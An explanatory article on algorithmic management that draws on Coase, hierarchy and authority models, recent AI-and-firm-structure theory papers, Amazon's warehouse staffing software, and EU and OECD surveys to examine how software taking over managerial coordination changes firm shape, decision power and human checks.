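# Automating Management: What Happens to Firms, Decision Power and Human Checks When Software Does the Coordinating

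## What do managers do that software could take over?

Managers organise other people's work, while frontline workers make the product or serve the customer directly. Most discussion of automation concerns machines that do frontline work, such as welding robots on a car line or self-service tills. Software now also does some of what managers do, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management, whether the software does a task wholly or partly. A program that draws up a shop's weekly rota is a modest example. An app that offers a courier the next delivery, sets the fee and times the trip takes over much more of the manager's work.

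It isn't obvious why anyone gives orders at work. Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices, with workers moving to wherever pay rises. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from one department to another "because he is ordered to", not because relative prices have changed.

Coase's explanation was that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out the going price, then negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. This is harder when the buyer cannot say in advance what he will want. A company that hires a warehouse worker in January does not know which aisle will be busy on a Thursday in March. An employment contract deals with both problems, because one contract replaces many and the worker agrees to obey directions "within certain limits" in return for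 pay. The manager then fills in the details day by day.

Directing people also has a coordination cost, the time and money spent fitting their work together. Coase expected this cost to rise as a firm took on more activities and the person in charge made more mistakes. A firm would grow until organising one more transaction inside it cost as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. New technology can move that point in either direction. The telephone, in Coase's example, makes it cheaper both to direct distant staff and to deal with outside suppliers, so its effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more.

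### Seven functions

The supervisor of a night shift in a supermarket warehouse does at least seven different things.

- She assigns work: four people on the delivery bay tonight, two on frozen goods.
- She monitors it, walking over at midnight to see whether the bay is keeping up.
- She evaluates people, and at the end of the month recommends one of the temporary staff for a permanent job.
- She solves exceptions, such as a pallet that arrives without a label.
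- She passes information up and down. Head office learns from her that the new crates split, and the shift learns from her that delivery times have changed.
- She settles conflicts when two teams want the only forklift.
- She answers for results. If the shelves are empty at eight in the morning, the store manager rings her.

Amazon's warehouses provide examples of software for the first three. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. For monitoring and evaluating, Amazon has ADAPT, the Associate Development and Performance Tracker. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, had only limited public information about ADAPT, but describes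 it as software that managers use to track productivity, quality, safety and behaviour and to give positive and negative feedback. CBS News, citing documents obtained by The Verge, reported that an automated system at Amazon could issue termination notices to workers who missed their productivity targets. Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that the software alone was responsible for firing people, because managers may intervene.

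In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) sort economists' models of hierarchy into three families. In the first, known as knowledge hierarchies, workers solve common problems and pass rarer ones up to managers. In the second, the firm has to delegate because one chief executive can process only so much information. In the third, managers keep subordinates working towards the firm's aims by monitoring them and offering the prospect of promotion. Software could therefore displace managers in several ways. A program that answers workers' questions removes one reason for having a manager, and a program that condenses fifty reports into a page removes another.

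Resolving conflicts takes authority as well as knowledge. Two packers can take a dispute to the supervisor they share, but a dispute between departments has to go up to the first manager with authority over both (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026, *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*). Software can prevent some of these disputes, for example by providing a shared booking calendar for the forklift.

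Answering for results is the hardest function to hand over, since nobody can meaningfully dismiss or fine a program. The economist Frank Knight imagined a world without uncertainty in which managers might still coordinate people, but purely as routine and "without responsibility of any sort". Real managers have to act on opinion rather than knowledge. Coase did not accept that this explains why firms exist, because a business can buy good judgement as advice, and a contractor can take on a job for a fixed sum with nobody directing the work. Knight's distinction between routine coordination and judgement that someone has to answer for is still useful, because a firm can automate the routine part without settling who is responsible for the rest.

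Automation can take over part of a manager's decision-making as well as the physical work of the people they manage. Amazon presented an example of each on a company page from October 2025. Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms, could pick, stow and consolidate about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores. It would have reduced the number of people lifting boxes without changing who supervised them, but Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026. Project Eluna is an AI system that advises operations managers, drawing on live and past data from a whole building. A manager can ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, so part of the judgement about where they should work comes from the program.

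### Four measures of a hierarchy

People who call a company "flat" may mean any of four measures. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. Layers are the levels of authority between the chief executive and the frontline. Managerial intensity is the share of all employees who are managers. Decentralisation means moving decision rights from the centre of the firm towards the people doing the work. A decision right is the recognised power to decide a matter such as a price, a shift or a dismissal.

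Simple arithmetic shows how strongly the span affects the number of managers. Suppose a firm has 10,000 frontline workers and every manager supervises six people. The workers need 1,667 supervisors, who need 278 managers above them, who need 47, and so on up to one chief executive. Wider spans give much smaller hierarchies:

| Span of control | Managers at each level, from the bottom up | All managers | Levels of managers | Managerial intensity |
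|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,667 + 278 + 47 + 8 + 2 + 1 | 2,003 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 12 | 834 + 70 + 6 + 1 | 911 | 4 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 200 + 4 + 1 | 205 | 3 | 2.0% |

If a firm has N frontline workers and each manager has s direct reports, it needs roughly N/(s − 1) managers, arranged in log N / log s levels, rounded up. Doubling s from 6 to 12 therefore removes more than half the managers but only two of the six levels.

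Most of the saving comes from first-line supervisors, who make up five in every six managers at a span of six. If software let each of them handle twelve people, and every manager above them kept a span of six, the total number of managers would fall to 1,002.

Real firms are less tidy, and how many layers they appear to have depends in large part on how researchers count. Ewens and Giroud inferred the ranking of jobs in US public companies from the job moves people list in online CVs, and found ten layers in the average firm. That figure is not comparable with the six in the table, because their layers are groups of jobs with similar duties and rank. Two grades of clerk may form two layers although neither supervises the other. Studies that rely on occupation codes never find more than four layers.

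In the table, span, layers and managerial intensity move together only because every manager has the same span. Gulati and colleagues compare two firms, A and B, to show how these measures can diverge. Each has ten employees, five of whom are managers, so managerial intensity is 50% in both, but A has the wider average span and B has more layers. An analyst comparing spans would conclude that A had more capacity to supervise its staff, while one counting layers would conclude that B did.

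Two firms with five managers and five workers each can be organised very differently. In firm A, the chief executive supervises the four other managers, who share the five workers among them. In firm B, the managers form a chain, each with a single subordinate, until the last one, who supervises all five workers. A has two levels of managers and B has five. Researchers typically calculate the average span (the number of direct subordinates per manager) at each level, then average across levels, which gives about 2.6 for A and 1.8 for B.

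These counts don't show who makes the decisions. Gulati and colleagues separate tools that let each manager supervise more people, such as monitoring software, from tools that reduce workers' need for supervision, such as shared project boards on which a team plans its own tasks. Either kind lets a firm manage with fewer managers, but only the second reliably moves decisions towards the workers, who decide more about their own tasks or settle matters directly with colleagues. With the first kind, fewer managers can exercise as much control as before. For the same reason, a firm can flatten, meaning reduce its number of layers, and still have headquarters decide everything.

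### Formal and real authority

A complete list of who holds which decision rights can still mislead, because the person entitled to decide may simply approve what someone else proposes. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

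Their model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate. The two must choose a project, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. By making an effort the superior learns the values with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice might turn out much worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Finding out costs her g(E), so her expected payoff is

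u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is. If he is informed half the time and she is informed 80% of the time, his judgement prevails in 10% of cases. If she becomes busier and is informed only 20% of the time, it prevails in 40%, although nobody's formal powers have changed. He also has more reason to make an effort when she overrules him less, which raises his share further. Aghion and Tirole see a trade-off for the superior, who gains a subordinate with more initiative but loses control.

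In their account, the conditions that shift real authority downwards include a wide span of control, which makes it harder to check on each subordinate, and urgency, which leaves no time to investigate. A manager with fifty subordinates and a new staffing recommendation every three minutes faces both. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies this to software, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

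The argument about information applies to programs as well as subordinates, but the argument about initiative does not, because a program does not lose motivation when a manager overrules it. When a program's recommendation differs from what the manager wants, the reason may be an objective that somebody else chose for the software. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), how much authority then shifts depends on who can evaluate the outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility for the decision.

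Amazon's staffing software is a practical test of this. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of internal documents and messages obtained by Business Insider, reports that some warehouse managers ignored the software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch the automation off or worked around it in other ways. Some of them thought a warehouse changes too quickly for an algorithm to follow. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, reports the complaint that the system failed to detect urgency and moved workers away from areas that needed more of them. These managers knew their own floor and wanted more staff on it than the software recommended, so they overruled it, as an informed superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

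Amazon staff concluded in one internal document that good recommendations were not enough unless the system also enforced limits. Without enforcement, they wrote elsewhere, nobody could properly measure the algorithm's accuracy. A planning document listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon rejects the premise of the story. A spokesperson said that the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, that managers remain responsible for the final staffing decision and that the software only gives them better information. Both accounts may be accurate for a pilot in which managers can still reject the software's plan. If enforcement prevented managers from overriding a staffing plan, they would also lose the formal right to decide it, and that right would pass to whoever sets the software's objective and limits.

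## Why would cheaper coordination change the shape of a firm?

Software that plans staffing or answers workers' questions saves managers some time, no matter who sets its objective. A firm could use that time to assign more people to each manager, or to supervise the same people more closely. Which it chooses, and who makes the decisions as a result, depends on which part of the manager's work now takes less time.

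### Managers as people who answer questions

Much of the later work on knowledge hierarchies builds on the model in economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In the model, learning to solve a problem takes time and effort, so it would be wasteful for everyone in a firm to learn to solve rare ones. A worker who meets a rare problem does not know which colleague could solve it, so he takes it to his manager.

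Take an office that processes insurance claims, and let one unit of time be what a clerk needs for one claim. Suppose clerks cannot settle 20% of claims themselves, and each time they ask for help the manager spends half a unit. Each clerk then uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the manager's time, so one manager can support ten clerks. In general:

span = 1 / (time to help with one problem × share of problems passed up)

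Halving either term doubles the span. If a better case file lets the manager answer in a quarter of a unit, the span is 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20. If a searchable guide lets clerks settle half the difficult claims on their own, the span is also 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20.

The organisation chart would look the same either way, but the clerks' jobs would differ. With the guide, they decide 90% of claims instead of 80%. With the quicker answers, they still decide 80% at first, but that share will probably fall, because knowledgeable clerks cost more and a firm whose managers can answer questions quickly has less reason to pay for them.

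Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, give a formula for this adjustment, using a two-level version of Garicano's model in which managers can solve every problem. The firm pays a worker who can solve a share x of problems a wage of w + ½kx², so each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. If helping takes t units of a manager's time, the most profitable choice is

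x = (k + 2w)·t / 2k

so x falls in proportion to t. With the wage values from their figures (w = 0.25, k = 0.8), halving t from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the share of problems that workers solve alone from 41% to 20%. The span widens from 3.4 to 5.0. It does not double, because the workers now ask more often.

Evidence from before generative AI fits this contrast. Gulati and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that companies with intranets tended to give workers less autonomy. Companies with systems that gave staff access to knowledge, such as planning and computer-aided design software, gave workers more autonomy, and their plant managers had more direct reports. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) found that firms investing more in communication technology had more levels of management. Like Garicano, they reasoned that when it is easier to ask the level above, workers ask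 more often, which makes a taller hierarchy worthwhile.

### Two ways to need fewer managers

The managers in Garicano's model only solve problems, but real managers also monitor people and settle disputes. Gulati and colleagues cover these functions too, by distinguishing tools that raise managers' capacity to supervise from tools that lower workers' need for supervision. They assume that a firm tries to match the supervision its managers can provide to the supervision its staff need.

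Suppose 1,000 workers each need a tenth of a manager's time, so the firm employs 100 managers. If a monitoring dashboard doubles what each manager can oversee, 50 managers can supply as much supervision as 100 did. If a shared project board instead halves the supervision workers need, the firm also needs only 50 managers, but they supply half as much supervision. The firm saves the same amount on payroll either way, but only the project board necessarily means that workers have taken over something managers used to do. Gulati and colleagues therefore argue that a fall in managerial intensity cannot by itself identify the mechanism, and that researchers should also check whether decentralisation rose.

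The calculation changes one side of the balance and holds the other fixed, but many products will change both. A chatbot that answers clerks' questions reduces their need for a manager. If it also sends the manager a weekly summary of who asked what, it increases her capacity to monitor them. Gulati and colleagues allow for such mixtures, and the net effect on decision rights then depends on which change is larger. A firm may also respond to cheaper supervision by supervising more, for instance by checking every call instead of one in fifty. It would then lose fewer managers than the calculation suggests, or none.

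### Control lost between layers

Firms have a reason besides managers' salaries to care about how many layers of management they have. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that the loss of control from one level to the next ultimately limits a firm's size. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat. Reports passed up a company and instructions passed down it become distorted in the same way, even when everyone shares the same aims, and conflicting aims make the distortion worse.

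Williamson measured control by α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every link and the firm has n levels, counting the workers, the top executive's control over the workers is α to the power n − 1. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with unequal links. If 90% of the executive's instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5% of them as intended.

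Wide spans therefore have a benefit as well as a drawback, because they reduce the number of levels. A firm with 100 workers needs three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. Managers with five people can explain things more carefully, but instructions pass through one more manager. With ten people per manager, if 90% of an instruction survives each of the two links, the executive keeps 81% control. With five, the executive keeps more control only if over 93% survives each of the three links.

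The same loss limits growth. In Williamson's model, adding a level multiplies the workforce by the span s but output only by αs. With a span of ten and an α of 0.9, each new level brings ten times the workers but only nine times the output, and at some point further expansion is no longer profitable.

Software can raise α as well as the span. An app that delivers headquarters' instructions word for word to every phone removes most of the garbling. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts control over three links from 73% to 97%. The firm then has less reason to remove layers. It can grow further with a hierarchy of the same shape, and headquarters has closer control.

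Economists have disputed how far loss of control limits firms. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that this depends on how supervision works, and that no limit arises if employees cannot tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument because they think it needs too many extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation by Camacho and White (1981). The dispute matters more now than it did in 1978 because software that records work continuously comes close to meeting Calvo and Wellisz's condition, since a worker can never assume that nobody is looking.

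### A floor under the cost of each reporting line

Recent papers apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI. The three discussed below are pure theory, so their figures show how the formulas behave and are not estimates from firms.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, starts from the cost of a single reporting line, meaning the share of a manager's time that one subordinate takes up. AI removes the routine part of this cost. What remains is a floor, made up of consequential decisions that still need a person. Farach, who works at Microsoft, gives the example of a newsroom, where AI can draft routine briefs but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. If K is the firm's stock of AI, γ its effectiveness, c₀ the starting cost and f the floor, the cost of each line is

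c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

and the manager's span is 1/c. As K grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the span rises towards 1/f.

If each subordinate initially takes up 0.125 of a manager's time and the floor is 0.02, the span starts at 8 and can never pass 50. The table compares this case with a floor of zero and gives the number of managers for 10,000 frontline workers, again using the approximation N/(s − 1).

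| AI divides the routine cost by | Span, floor of 0.02 | Managers | Span, no floor | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 8 | 1,429 | 8 | 1,429 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 782 | 16 | 667 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 428 | 40 | 256 |
| 10 | 32.8 | 315 | 80 | 127 |
| 100 | 47.5 | 215 | 800 | 13 |
| no limit | 50 | 204 | no limit | 0 |

The two cases differ little in the early rows, so a firm that had only halved its routine costs could hardly tell whether it had a floor. In the later rows, a firm with a floor keeps a thin layer of managers, while a firm without one keeps almost none.

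Only work that takes some minimum time for each additional subordinate, such as deciding whether to dismiss that person, can cap the number of people a manager can supervise. If she spends half her week on a budget that takes equally long for five people or fifty, she can supervise half as many people as she otherwise could, but that number still grows indefinitely as the time each person requires falls toward zero.

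The result depends on whether AI lowers the floor. Farach excludes decisions that a firm can cheaply try out before committing, since enough computing power turns those into routine work. He also says that he imposes the floors and does not measure them. The nearest evidence he discusses is a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), who tested AI models on choices between alternative paths in software and research projects. Accuracy fell from 62.3% where the deciding evidence had already appeared to 21.0% where it would emerge only after substantial further work. That is consistent with a floor, but training then raised one model's accuracy on engineering choices by 17.9 percentage points, so training may lower some of what looks like a floor. A floor that comes from accountability would be more durable, because someone must still answer for a dismissal even when predictions improve.

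Counting layers can't settle the matter either. Ewens and Giroud found that US public firms had fewer layers after adopting AI, but Farach's model implies this with or without a floor. He proposes measuring how much time managers spend per subordinate reviewing consequential decisions, before and after a firm automates the routine work. If that time stays the same while the time spent on everything else shrinks, the floor exists.

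Farach also derives what happens to managers' pay. He assumes that the pool of managers is fixed and that the firm gives each manager workers in proportion to her capacity, with equally skilled teams on average. He also assumes that each manager receives a fixed share of her team's output. A manager's pay is then proportional to her span raised to the power of the workers' share of output, which he sets at 0.65 in his examples. If two managers have floors of 0.02 and 0.04, their spans end up at 50 and 25, and the first earns 2^0.65, or about 1.57, times as much as the second. The speed at which AI cuts their routine work doesn't affect this final ratio.

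Floors affect the path of pay inequality. If every manager has the same floor, pay starts equal, spreads out while the more skilled managers gain faster from AI, and then converges as everyone reaches the same ceiling. If the managers with lower floors also approach their ceilings faster, inequality rises above its final level before falling back. In Farach's example with twenty managers, the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same, close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything) rises from 0 to 0.279, then settles at 0.228. Without floors, inequality keeps rising, provided that skilled managers gain more from AI. The September 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier version's claim that a floor would not change the broad picture.

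These pay results apply only to managers who keep their jobs. The model assumes a fixed pool of managers, none of whom lose their posts when spans widen, so it doesn't cover the pay of the managers in the table who are no longer needed.

### Spans that narrow before they widen

Farach holds workers' skills fixed, so better AI can only widen a manager's span. Xu and colleagues let the firm change whom it hires, and find that the span narrows at first. They distinguish four uses of generative AI, depending on whether it works with junior workers or senior experts, and whether it does the work itself or helps a person do it. The AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so the firm has a person check its work.

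| Use of AI | Who does the checking | Knowledge the firm wants from junior workers | Span as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the easier tasks in place of workers | Workers | More | Narrows, then widens |
| Helps workers with tasks beyond their knowledge | Experts | Less | Narrows, then widens |
| Answers workers' questions in place of experts | Experts | Less | Drops on adoption, then widens |
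| Helps experts answer questions faster | Experts | Less | Narrows, then widens |

When AI takes over easier tasks, workers still spend some time on each one. Suppose checking an answer takes 0.4 of the time needed to do the task by hand, redoing a wrong answer takes 0.8, and the AI errs 10% of the time. An automated task then takes a worker 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the time it would take by hand. If the AI does 40% of tasks, the firm needs 21% fewer workers. It also needs 18% fewer experts, because it hires people who can solve 51% of problems alone instead of 41%, and they ask for help less often. The number of workers falls slightly more than the number of experts, so the span (workers per expert) narrows from 3.4 to 3.3. When the AI does 80% of tasks, the span is 5.8, because workers can check only what they understand. The firm therefore has to hire people who can solve at least 80%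 of problems, and they seldom need an expert.

The span narrows slightly in this example, and checking does not cause the narrowing. Setting both the checking time and the error rate to zero in Xu and colleagues' formula gives the same minimum span, reached when the AI does 19% of tasks instead of 36%.

The effect is much larger when AI answers workers' questions. The consulting firm McKinsey has such a system, Lilli, which answers junior employees' queries from the firm's own knowledge. Suppose a consultation takes 0.8 of a time unit, a check takes 0.3 and the AI errs 10% of the time. Before adoption, workers solve 65% of problems alone and the span is 3.6. Adoption becomes profitable once the AI can handle the easiest 48% of problems. The firm then hires cheaper workers who can solve only 31% alone, and the span drops to 2.1 because much more work needs an expert's answer or check. The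 span returns to 3.6 only when the AI can handle about 96% of problems. If the AI needed no checking, the span would still drop at adoption, but it would recover once the AI could handle 65%. The span narrows because the firm hires less knowledgeable people, and checking for the AI's errors delays the recovery.

Xu and colleagues conclude that firms that cut layers early, expecting later savings, risk bottlenecks in handling exceptions and controlling quality. The warning applies most where AI lets a firm hire less knowledgeable juniors, because the firm then needs more experts for the same amount of work. In the version where AI does the workers' easier tasks, the firm needs fewer experts from the start.

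Several assumptions produce these results. The modelled firm checks every AI output, whereas many real firms would check a sample and accept some errors. Experts know everything in the basic version, but the results hold when Xu and colleagues relax this assumption. The firm also replaces its workers at no cost with people who have exactly the right knowledge, which probably makes the drop at adoption look more sudden than it would be. Xu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold best where an answer is clearly right or wrong and errors are expensive, as in software or legal work, and less well in creative work. Their experts represent middle managers only in handling exceptions and checking quality, and do not allocate shifts or settle disputes.

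### Why the pressure might peak in the middle

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) approaches the question as a comparison of costs, position by position. Each person and each AI agent has a cost per unit of time, to which the firm adds a penalty for risk. For the AI this covers unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. Moving a task from a person to an AI agent saves money exactly when

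AI cost + AI risk penalty < human cost + human risk penalty

Costs in the model are linear, so the firm gives the whole task to whichever agent is cheaper and switches all at once when the other becomes cheaper. It splits the task only if the agents cost the same or a rule, such as a minimum human share, requires it.

The cost of a human worker rises steeply with rank. In a firm with D layers of managers, each step up multiplies the cost by 1 + r₀D, where r₀ measures how fast coordination costs grow. With four layers and an r₀ of 0.05, each level costs 1.2 times the one below, and the chief executive costs about 2.1 times as much as a frontline worker. The paper assumes that AI's cost rises no faster with rank than a person's. If the AI is also no more expensive at the bottom, its cost advantage is at least as large at the top as lower down.

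On cost alone, then, chief executives would be the first to go. The paper sets against this a second factor, the feasibility of substitution, which is lowest near the top because accountability, regulation and reputation weigh most heavily there. Multiplying the cost saving by the feasibility gives an index of exposure for each level. Whether it peaks in the middle depends on how quickly feasibility falls, as these invented figures for a firm with four levels of managers show:

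| Level | Cost saving | Feasibility, case 1 | Exposure, case 1 | Feasibility, case 2 | Exposure, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Upper middle | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower middle | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| First-line | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two cases differ only in how feasible it is to replace the top executive, and that difference moves the peak from upper middle management to the top. The paper's result requires the two factors to cross in a particular way. The paper states that this is an assumption and that its cost equations do not imply it. The prediction about middle managers therefore depends on firms protecting the very top much more than the levels just below it. That is plausible, since boards and regulators want a person to hold responsible, but the paper does not measure it.

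*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also derives that AI can make firms flatter, but here its assumption is even closer to its conclusion. It assumes that, in any firm with more layers than an all-human firm would choose, removing a layer would not raise costs once AI is available. It follows almost at once that AI gives the firm no reason to add layers. The number of layers falls only if removing one from the best all-human hierarchy also saves money. Wider spans then follow by arithmetic. A firm that keeps 10,000 frontline positions and goes from four layers of managers to three needs an average span of about 22 instead of 10, whether or not its managers or software can handle it.

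## How much of managers' work does software already do, and how well?

The models in the last section assume that software can do part of a manager's job. Several large surveys have asked employers and workers how much of it software already does. The answers range from a tenth of workers to nine in ten firms, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

### What managers report

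The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) is the most detailed survey of employers. In 2024 interviewers phoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries and asked whether the firm provided software that fully or partly automated any of 15 tasks. Four of the tasks involve instructing workers, such as allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven involve monitoring them, such as tracking working time, speed or location, and four involve evaluating them, such as setting targets or penalising poor work.

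| | At least one tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating | Usual number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% | 10 or more |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% | 3 to 5 |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% | 1 |

The European countries differ little from one another, with 81% of firms in France and 76% in Italy using at least one tool.

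These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. Software that records when people arrive and leave counts, even if nobody uses the data. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that 44% of firms in Europe have software that tracks working time, but only 6% use software to monitor the content or tone of calls and emails, and 5% to detect fatigue. Across all six countries in the OECD survey, more firms use software to reward good work (23%) than to sanction poor work (14%).

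All 15 tasks belong to three of the warehouse supervisor's seven functions: assigning work, monitoring it and evaluating people. The survey did not cover software that handles exceptions, passes information between levels or settles disputes, so a firm could use all 15 tools and still rely on people for everything else a manager does. Managers' answers about their own jobs are consistent with this. Among those surveyed, 60% said they now needed more analytical skill, such as interpreting data, and only 3% said they needed less. In addition, 32% said they needed more social skills, such as conflict resolution and empathy.

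In the same survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions. Among European managers, 65% reported having more information, 58% deciding faster and 39% having more autonomy to decide. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers had no independent measure of whether the decisions got better. American managers commonly believe that the tools reduce bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often see no effect or an increase.

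Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use these tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common were unclear accountability after a wrong decision (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). The second problem affects who really decides, because a manager who cannot see why the software recommended a rota is in much the same position as the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

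Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits or a complaints channel. The OECD wants more research on whether these safeguards work.

### What workers report

Workers give lower figures than managers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, used a 2024 survey and found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets working hours for 10%.

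The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used a stricter test. In late 2024 and early 2025 its interviewers telephoned 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries and asked whether automatic systems did certain managerial jobs "with little or no human input". The main results, from Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, cover eight practices:

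| What the automatic system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working time | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions they must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts after a low rating | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% |

Oddly, more workers report automatic shifts under the stricter test (24%) than tell Eurofound that a program sets their hours (10%). The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The Joint Research Centre asked about rosters allocated "via a digital device", so someone whose roster arrives in an app may well answer yes even if a manager wrote it.

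The choice of question can matter more than the choice of country. These are five estimates for Germany alone, four of them compiled by De Micheli and colleagues:

| Who answered | What counted | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, OECD survey | The firm provides at least one of 15 tools | 78% |
| Workers, Eurobarometer | Digital technologies, including AI, manage people at their workplace | 47.5% |
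| Workers, European Working Conditions Survey | A computer program influences their work | 38.1% |
| Workers, Joint Research Centre | An automatic system allocates their shifts | 23% |
| Establishments, survey by the EU's safety and health agency | Machines or software allocate work or monitor performance | 16.5% |

Some of the gap arises because employer surveys count firms rather than workers. If a firm of 1,000 people uses scheduling software only in its call centre, the whole firm counts as an adopter but most of its workers are unaffected. The OECD also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which use such software less. But the difference between the two employer surveys is too large for firm size alone to explain, and much of the rest must come from the OECD's longer list of tools. The surveys also rank countries differently: Denmark has the highest share of affected workers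 in the European Working Conditions Survey, at 70%, but is below the EU average in the Eurobarometer. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that the surveys cannot provide a clear benchmark.

The surveys agree more about where the software is used. Clerical workers and machine operators report it most. In finance, 34% of workers say a program allocates their tasks and 35% say one monitors their performance, according to Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*. In transport, the figures are 25% and 31%. Some of this use may have little to do with saving managers' time, because banks must guard against insider trading and transport firms must enforce safety rules.

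### Advice and decisions

A survey may not distinguish a tool that advises a manager from one that decides for her. De Micheli and colleagues separate three levels. A dashboard of performance figures assists the manager, who still has to interpret them. A scheduling tool augments her work by drafting a rota that she can change or reject. In automated management, the software itself allocates tasks or rejects job applications. They find that most systems outside ride-hailing and delivery platforms assist or augment managers, though these systems often still make work more intense.

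Whether management is augmented or automated depends on what the manager does with the software's proposals. Suppose a shop manager receives a draft rota for forty people every Thursday. If she moves six shifts because she knows who has exams and who has fallen out with whom, the software has advised her. If she approves the draft without checking it, the software has in effect decided, though her firm would truthfully tell a survey that a manager signs off every rota. Her staff couldn't tell the difference either, because they see only the final rota. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need records of how often managers change the proposals and whether the changes help.

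Software can also take over one management function while managers regain another. Eurofound summarises a study by Nilsson and colleagues (2024) of two logistics companies in Sweden, where managers used to give warehouse workers lists of orders to pick. The workers now get detailed instructions on a handheld device. Most found the change constraining and stressful, although support from the company and a say in how it used the system could reduce this. For evaluation, however, the companies replaced output figures with assessments of quality, which brought managers' judgement back into appraisals, and workers generally welcomed it.

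### Job interviews run by AI

The best evidence on whether software does a manager's job well comes from hiring, because a firm can randomly assign applicants to a person or a program and then see who gets the job and who stays. Surveys can't show how well the software does.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was filling 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned these applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview together with a standardised test and made every hiring decision.

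Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18% more started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had forecast the opposite. The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel conclude from the transcripts that the AI interviewed applicants more consistently, which gave recruiters a better basis for comparing them.

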